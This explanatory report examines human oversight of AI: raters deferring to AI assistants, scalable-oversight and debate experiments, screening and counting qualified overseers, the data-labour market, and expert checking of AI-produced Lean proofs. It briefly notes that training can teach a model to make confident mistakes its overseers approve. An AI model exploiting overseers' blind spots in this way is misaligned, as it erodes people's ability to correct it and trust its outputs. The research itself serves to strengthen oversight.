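Paying people for accuracy did not stop them from deferring to the AI. Some could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their judgements right, but the bonus hardly changed their overall accuracy, and the AI's wrong verdicts still misled them.

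AI critiques have a similar limit. Jain and colleagues describe CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2024 to find bugs in code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

### Whether help makes up for a lack of skill

Few studies directly compare experts and non-experts using the same assistant. The closest evidence comes from a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, when people from the same pool had had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the hard sentences was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% earlier. Practice seems to have raised accuracy about as much as the best kind of AI help did, although accuracy may also have risen because some of the less accurate people dropped out.

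The quotations no longer made a significant difference to these practised people. When the assistant also showed its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, their accuracy fell to 70.0% (p = 0.004). So AI help narrowed the gap between more and less skilled overseers, but partly by making the more skilled ones less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on beginners and then gives it to its most skilled overseers could lower the quality of its data without noticing.

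A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) is consistent with this. According to *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the review found that people working with an AI usually did better than either did alone if the people were better than the AI to begin with. If the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. As an assistant improves, a person therefore needs more skill to add anything.

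### An apparent success

Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiment seemed to be an exception, because people who could chat with the model did better than either the model or people working alone. Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for part of the result: people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

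This strategy can work well even if the person has no ability to judge the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they score 55%. If the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, the person can answer the 40% they know, copy the model on the rest, and score 79%. This is 14 points better than the model alone, even though the person caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer.

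The advantage shrinks as the model improves. If k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy, the strategy beats the model by k(1 − m). With k at 40%, the gain falls from 14 points when the model is 65% accurate to 2 points when it is 95% accurate. If the person is also wrong on 5% of the questions they think they know, the gain disappears when the model reaches 95%, and above that they would do better to accept every answer. The company most needs oversight on the questions nobody on the team knows, and on those the person approves all of the model's mistakes.

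The evidence for this explanation comes from questions on factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and people who sent none did best. This pattern would fit people mostly knowing the answer or quickly accepting the model's, but harder questions might also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories. People had no time to finish the stories, so they could rarely answer from their own knowledge. Deference probably explains part of the success on factual questions, but it does not explain the gains on stories.

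### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, chatting with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. Recchia and colleagues gave them the questioning techniques that had seemed to help in 2022, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each option separately. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time.

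Half of these people also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. But they did better on the questions the model got wrong, and generally moved less towards its answer. Like the opposing reports in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the arguments reduced deference without producing a clear overall gain.

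Some people did catch mistakes. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself or combined its replies to work out the answer.

The participants also took reasoning tests. Those who were better with numbers tended to answer slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.25), as did those who were better at syllogisms, which are short logical arguments (0.15). Scores on two other reasoning tests showed no link to accuracy. Each person answered only four questions, so accuracy scores depended heavily on luck and the true relationship could be stronger.

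People had much more time in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

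After roughly 16 hours of research each, people with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Experts who reviewed the guidance for questions that GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

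Finding no contradiction is good evidence only for someone who would have recognised one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and neither a surgeon nor a layperson would ever reject a right answer. If the surgeon would spot 80% of wrong answers and the layperson only 20%, finding nothing wrong should raise the surgeon's confidence to 94% and the layperson's to 79%. The less domain knowledge overseers have, the less finding no mistake should reassure them, so every overseer needs enough judging skill to recognise the limits of their own search.

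### Replies to the pessimistic results

Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to two simple methods and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and debate helped in the experiments where the debaters could quote from a text the judge hadn't read. Most of their participants were also laypeople answering questions on specialised subjects. Previous legal or medical experience was not linked to better answers in the second experiment, but this is a weak test because the analysis combined all four subjects. Answers on surgery and Lojban could easily have masked a lawyer's advantage on the legal questions.

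Another reply is that companies can avoid showing overseers the answer too early. Jain and colleagues got better results from showing people quotations than from showing them verdicts, and cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide for themselves first. But this is difficult when the overseer's job is to judge the model's answer. Someone marking a chatbot's reply about warfarin has to read the reply, and will probably assume the chatbot usually gets such questions right.

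A company could also use people only where they improve the results, as Jain and colleagues did by using them for the sentences on which the AI was unsure. This works if the AI's mistakes are mostly in the cases where it is unsure. It doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently, including any that training has taught it to make because overseers approve of them.

### Signs of deference and how to measure it

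An overall accuracy score can hide deference to the AI assistant. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the Google DeepMind work, Bridgers (2024) recommends separating the cases where the assistant was right from those where it was wrong. People are trusting the assistant too much if they do worse than unaided people when it is wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes when it is right. In the table above, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations reduced under-trust but caused over-trust.

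This measure can be unfair to the assistant, since its evidence may be sound even when its verdict is wrong. It is still the most useful single test, and a company can look for other signs alongside it:

- Overseers are no more accurate than they would be if they accepted every AI answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend this comparison for all tests of oversight methods.
- They agree with the AI almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right.
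- Their confidence in wrong answers rises after they have checked them. To see this, the company has to record their confidence before and after.
- They justify their verdicts by saying that they found no contradiction or that the AI is usually right.
- They stop running tests or opening sources once they have an assistant. Time is a poor substitute for this measure, because every kind of help in Jain and colleagues' experiment made people slower.

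These tests need questions with known answers, including enough that the AI gets wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 ordinary questions will provide only 50 mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 61.5% to 45%, a company would need about 145 independent judgements from people with the assistant and another 145 from people without it. The company could save the AI's real mistakes as experts find them and mix them into overseers' normal work. The proportion should stay low, because overseers who expect frequent mistakes will be more suspicious than usual.

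## Screening, training and counting qualified overseers

A company can use questions with known answers to choose its overseers as well as to monitor them. It can also look at applicants' qualifications, compare their judgements with an expert's, ask how sure they are, or show them the same question twice. An unsuitable applicant could pass any one of these checks.

### Credentials and tests

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who work for companies that sell training data for a feature in The Verge. Longreads summarises the feature, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries it in Chinese. These companies advertise their workers' credentials. Surge AI, for example, promotes its Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians. Mercor has applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer called Melvin, which asks about their CV. Successful applicants then go through a background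 check and install monitoring software.

A pharmacist's licence is good evidence that its holder knows about warfarin and ibuprofen, but much weaker evidence that they will resist a well-argued wrong answer, follow instructions they disagree with, or read both answers at the end of a long day. A test made up of real comparisons between answers covers more of these qualities, but a short test is bad at picking out good overseers when they are rare.

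Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, of whom 100 would judge 85% of its comparisons correctly and 900 would judge 70% correctly. The company tests everyone on 20 comparisons with known answers and passes those who get at least 16 right. About 83% of the stronger applicants pass, as do about 24% of the weaker ones. That makes about 83 stronger and 214 weaker applicants, so only 28% of those who pass are from the stronger group. Those who pass average 74% accuracy, only slightly above the 71.5% average for all applicants.

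The table compares this test with some alternatives for the same 1,000 applicants.

| Test | 70%-accurate applicants who pass | 85%-accurate applicants who pass | Share of passers who are 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, pass mark 16 | 24% | 83% | 28% |
| 20 questions, pass mark 18 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Two tests of 20 questions, pass mark 16 on each | 6% | 69% | 58% |
| 100 questions, pass mark 80 | 2% | 93% | 86% |

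Raising the pass mark to 18 doubles the share of qualified people among those who pass, but it turns away six in ten qualified applicants. Giving a second test to those who passed the first raises the share about as much and keeps many more qualified applicants. Most applicants never take the second test, so the average applicant answers only 26 questions. The 100-question test works by far the best, but at half an hour per question, it would take every applicant 50 hours.

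Credentials can help by changing who takes the test. If half the applicants were 85% accurate, 78% of those who passed the original 20-question test would also be 85% accurate. Recruiting from a better pool would therefore help the company more than adding a second test.

A test with known answers shows how people work when they know their job depends on it, and they may take less care afterwards. Applicants could also paste the questions into a chatbot, which would now outscore the specialists on many subjects.

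*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* sets out what makes a question suitable for a debate experiment, and most of it also applies to screening debate judges. The judge shouldn't know the answer beforehand, the wrong answer has to be plausible, and there must be something the judge can check. For example, two people who have seen the result of a coin toss can't usefully debate it in front of someone who hasn't, because that person has nothing to check. The debater defending the wrong answer also needs practice at lying, since unconvincing lies make judges seem more skilled than they are.

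### Agreement and confidence

Without an answer key, a company can screen applicants by comparing their answers with those of experts, other applicants, or people who had more time to think. Irving and Askell suggest all of these as filters and would prefer one that needs no outside source of truth. Researchers would still need known answers once, to test whether the filter works. Irving and Askell also warn that a filter could bias the choice of judges.

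Screening applicants by how often they agree with an expert can reject people who are more accurate than the expert. If the expert is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, an applicant who never makes a mistake will agree with the expert only 90% of the time. A company that required agreement on at least 19 of 20 questions would reject 61% of these perfect applicants. An applicant who made exactly the same mistakes as the expert, perhaps because they had read the same textbook, would agree every time. Before rejecting someone, the company should ask them to explain a few of the disagreements.

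Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. To test it, a company asks for a probability with each verdict and takes the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The average is the person's score, and lower is better. Among applicants who are each right 70% of the time, someone who always claims to be certain scores 0.30, and someone who always says 70% scores 0.21. Someone who says 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and is right at those rates, scores 0.17. This last applicant is no more accurate than the others, but the company can tell from their probabilities which half of their verdicts to send to someone else.

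Measuring an overseer's calibration takes many questions. Even with 100 verdicts at 80% confidence, the measured accuracy could be off by about eight points either way. Someone who is well calibrated on plain test questions may be overconfident about a persuasive model's answers, so the test should use such answers.

### The same question twice

Repeating a question is the easiest check, since it needs neither an answer key nor an expert. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two public datasets to measure how often people contradict themselves. In one dataset, people had scored chatbot replies on a scale of about 100 points. When someone scored the same or a very similar exchange more than once, the scores differed by at least 15 points in a fifth of cases. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

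In the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. The requests included three pairs that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the people into a more consistent half and a less consistent half and simulated panels of five. They report that removing inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. According to their appendix, the verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels contained only consistent people, and for 11 when they contained only inconsistent people. The 18.6% may count both changes, since the total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150.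 In that case, removing the inconsistent people changed about 11% of verdicts. Either percentage is large enough to matter to a company training a model to refuse harmful requests.

It is less clear that the new verdicts were better. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others would make a model more cautious. But the researchers measured consistency here by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of the same person's ratings, rather than by repeating questions. Requests on one theme can differ widely in severity. Someone who gives a mild request 20 and a graphic one 95 can therefore count as less consistent than someone who gives both 95, although the first person made a distinction that the second missed. This might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.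 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

Age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency between people, so companies could not have picked out the consistent ones from their CVs. With only 97 people, though, the analysis could have missed small effects. Consistency varied over four times as much between themes as between people, so a company whose overseers contradict themselves on one subject might do better to rewrite the questions than to replace them.

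For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who is guessing but not to rank the rest. Someone who agrees with their earlier answers 80% of the time could easily match on anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 repeats.

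Repeating a comparison, however many times, will not expose a systematic error. An overseer who always prefers the friendlier answer will choose it every time. Repeats also won't reveal that one overseer takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, because each is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people about how they understood the instructions, which most companies could do in a week.

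### Superjudges

Screening can only find skill that people already have, but Irving and Askell hope that researchers could also create it. They would like to find, train or assemble "superjudges", people who judge debates well enough that an AI could win only by being honest. The name comes from the "superforecasters" of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project.

The forecasting evidence is encouraging about all of these routes. The best forecasters stayed accurate for years, which rules out luck as the main explanation. If 1,000 equally good judges, each right 80% of the time, took a 20-question test, about 12 of them would get every question right by chance. On a second test, those 12 would average 16 correct answers, like everyone else. Superforecasters' scores didn't fall back in this way. Their success came from particular methods and habits of thought, and careful practice improved it. Among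 forecasters in general, a brief course in probability still made a significant difference one or two years later. Working in teams made superforecasters better still.

Judging AI differs from forecasting in ways that could weaken the analogy. An overseer may never find out whether a verdict was right, and so may be unable to learn from outcomes as forecasters do. A model in training also adapts to its overseers, because training gradually teaches it what they will believe, whereas world events don't adapt to forecasters. Much of the effort in forecasting research went into assembling enough good questions, which is harder when nobody knows the answers.

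Researchers have tested parts of this idea on AI oversight, and the results give some support to practice and very little to simply telling people what to do. Practice seems to have helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. Khan and colleagues' selected and trained judges did very well, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Written advice did not help Recchia and colleagues' participants. Discussion did not help Carro and colleagues' judges either, but they were strangers who talked for a few minutes, which is not much like a team of proven forecasters.

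In a fuller test, researchers would randomly assign people to a short course or no course, wait some weeks, and have them judge debates on an unfamiliar subject. The subject should be unfamiliar because Irving and Askell's plan depends on people's judging skill carrying over between fields. If it doesn't, a judge who does well on questions with an answer key may be no use on questions without one. Irving and Askell also propose trying tournaments, peer review and argument mapping, in which people diagram the structure of an argument.

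### How many people could qualify

Multiplying a population by the share of people who meet each requirement gives an estimate of supply. The table does this for one broad and one narrow field in the United States. The degree counts are round figures consistent with those of the National Center for Education Statistics, which recorded roughly 800,000 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in the ten years to 2022. Universities award around 2,000 doctorates in mathematics and statistics a year. The percentages for language and availability are assumptions, and the last two rows use the results of the 20-question test above.

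| Requirement | Computing, bachelor's degree | Mathematics or statistics, doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult population | 260 million | 260 million |
| Earned the degree in the last ten years | 800,000 | 20,000 |
| Fluent in English (95%) | 760,000 | 19,000 |
| Willing to work ten hours a week on this (5%) | 38,000 | 950 |
| Pass the test (30%) | 11,400 | 285 |
| Pass and are 85% accurate (28% of those who pass) | 3,200 | 80 |

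The count would be several times larger if it covered the whole world or included older graduates. Specialists might also do better on the test than the applicants in the example. But the language requirement has almost no effect only because the language is English. If one graduate in 200 could judge answers in Vietnamese, about 60 programmers and one or two mathematicians would pass.

Mathematics is a broad subject. If a question called for a speciality that 2% of the mathematicians shared, about six of the 285 would have it, and only one or two of those six would be 85% accurate.

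The number of overseers needed depends mainly on how long each judgement takes. Suppose a company wants 100,000 comparisons, each judged by three people so that they can vote. This takes 2,500 hours at half a minute per judgement and 150,000 hours at half an hour. If people work ten hours a week for 12 weeks, the company needs 21 people at the faster pace and 1,250 at the slower one.

The programmers who passed the test could finish even the slow version in less than two weeks. The 285 mathematicians would need a year, and the 80 good ones alone would need more than three and a half years. A company that needs mathematicians has to ask for far fewer comparisons, or have them write rubrics that other people or models can apply.

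### The market in 2026

Data companies used to need mostly generalists. As Dzieza explains, training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough for much practical work. By 2025 the industry was worried that progress would stall. Software, which programs can check, was the exception. AI companies therefore began paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work in other fields. A single task, with a question, an ideal answer and a rubric, can take hours to write.

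Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes firms recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. At that rate, the slow version of the comparison project would cost $60 million. Recruiters have also looked for chefs, private detectives and an expert in the humour of North American teenagers, a subject with no relevant degree that could be used to count qualified people.

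Scale AI and Mercor publish counts of people who have signed up, but neither has said how many passed a test of judging skill. Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees. Mercor says its network includes over five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Only about 30,000 people, or 0.6% of that network, work through Mercor in a given week.

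That casts some doubt on the assumption that 5% of qualified people are available. If only 0.6% were, the estimates would shrink to about 1,400 programmers and 34 mathematicians who passed the test. But many people in the network may be idle because Mercor has no work for them. Several workers Dzieza interviewed had waited weeks or months for a project to start, and when tasks appeared, hundreds of people rushed to claim them.

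Mercor's finances give a rough idea of how much the 30,000 contractors work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on a Mercor financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026 and had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June. About two-thirds goes to contractors, which would be some $3.7 million a day at June's rate, close to the more than $4 million that The Star reported later in the year. At $4 million a day, the 30,000 would earn an average of about $930 a week each. That would be about 21 hours' work at $45 an hour, a starting rate Dzieza saw advertised for copywriters, or about nine hours at $100.

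Together they would work between 280,000 and 620,000 hours a week, so they could finish the 150,000-hour project in a few days if all of them were qualified. The shortage is therefore of people with particular knowledge, not of educated people in general. A few AI developers are also competing for these people, since companies that build foundation models provide about 91% of Mercor's revenue.

The supply of qualified overseers depends partly on how bad the job market is. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says the work is done by laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Handshake, a job site for people starting their careers, reported in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen by 26%. If hiring recovered, some of the best overseers would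 probably be the first to leave. Established specialists with secure jobs are already hard to attract.

The companies also lose people because of how they run projects. Dzieza interviewed a former journalist he calls Katya. Her first project stopped after she had worked on it for two days, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. A later project required harder work in the same time and paid $8 an hour less. Almost everyone Dzieza spoke to described projects where demands rose, time limits shrank, pay fell and managers replaced people who couldn't keep up. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies such as Mercor have scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates.

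Turnover increases the amount of screening needed. If overseers stayed for four weeks instead of 12, the slow version of the project would need 3,750 people instead of 1,250. With a pass rate of 30%, about 12,600 people would have to take the test. At half an hour per question, they would spend 126,000 hours on it, nearly as many hours as the project would take. Paying good overseers enough to stay might well be cheaper.

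Time pressure can also make screening less effective. A retail specialist's limit for each task was cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to help her write questions that chatbots would fail, although the data companies strictly forbid using AI. A television writer read his instructions with the timer off to appear faster, and kept working unpaid when he went over the limit. A company that relied on his recorded hours would have underestimated how long the work took and might have cut the limit again.

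Workers usually don't know which company's model they are training or what the project is for. If their job is to judge as the model's designers would, not knowing who the designers are probably makes it harder.

### Five experts for one proof

In some fields, very few people could judge an AI's work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five scientists an AI-produced proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. David Gross chaired the committee, and the other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They weren't producing training data, but a company that wanted to reward a model for such a proof would need someone to make the same judgement.

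OpenAI had supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, which saved the committee an enormous amount of work. The written version ran to 1,147 pages. According to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), the committee planned to release the Lean version first and leave the written one for later.

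The computer could not check whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November they had found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. Someone who could read Lean but did not know the physics would probably have missed both problems.

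The committee needed weeks for this, but some mistakes of the same kind are easy to see. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The two-line version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof of it.

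Other statements take far longer to check. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. At a minute a line, a specialist could read those definitions in 93 hours, while reading all the code would take more than 4,000. But in November, Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

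Sometimes the formal proof proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but an overseer who saw only that the code had passed the checker could have approved all 290.

Machine checking reduces the hours of expert work, but the expert must also be able to read Lean or work with someone who can. If one in 20 of the 285 mathematicians who passed the test could do so, 14 would have to cover every branch of mathematics. The Yang–Mills committee has already run short of time. Other researchers have sent it several more submissions, and Douglas and colleagues plan to recruit more experts but cannot promise to review every submission.
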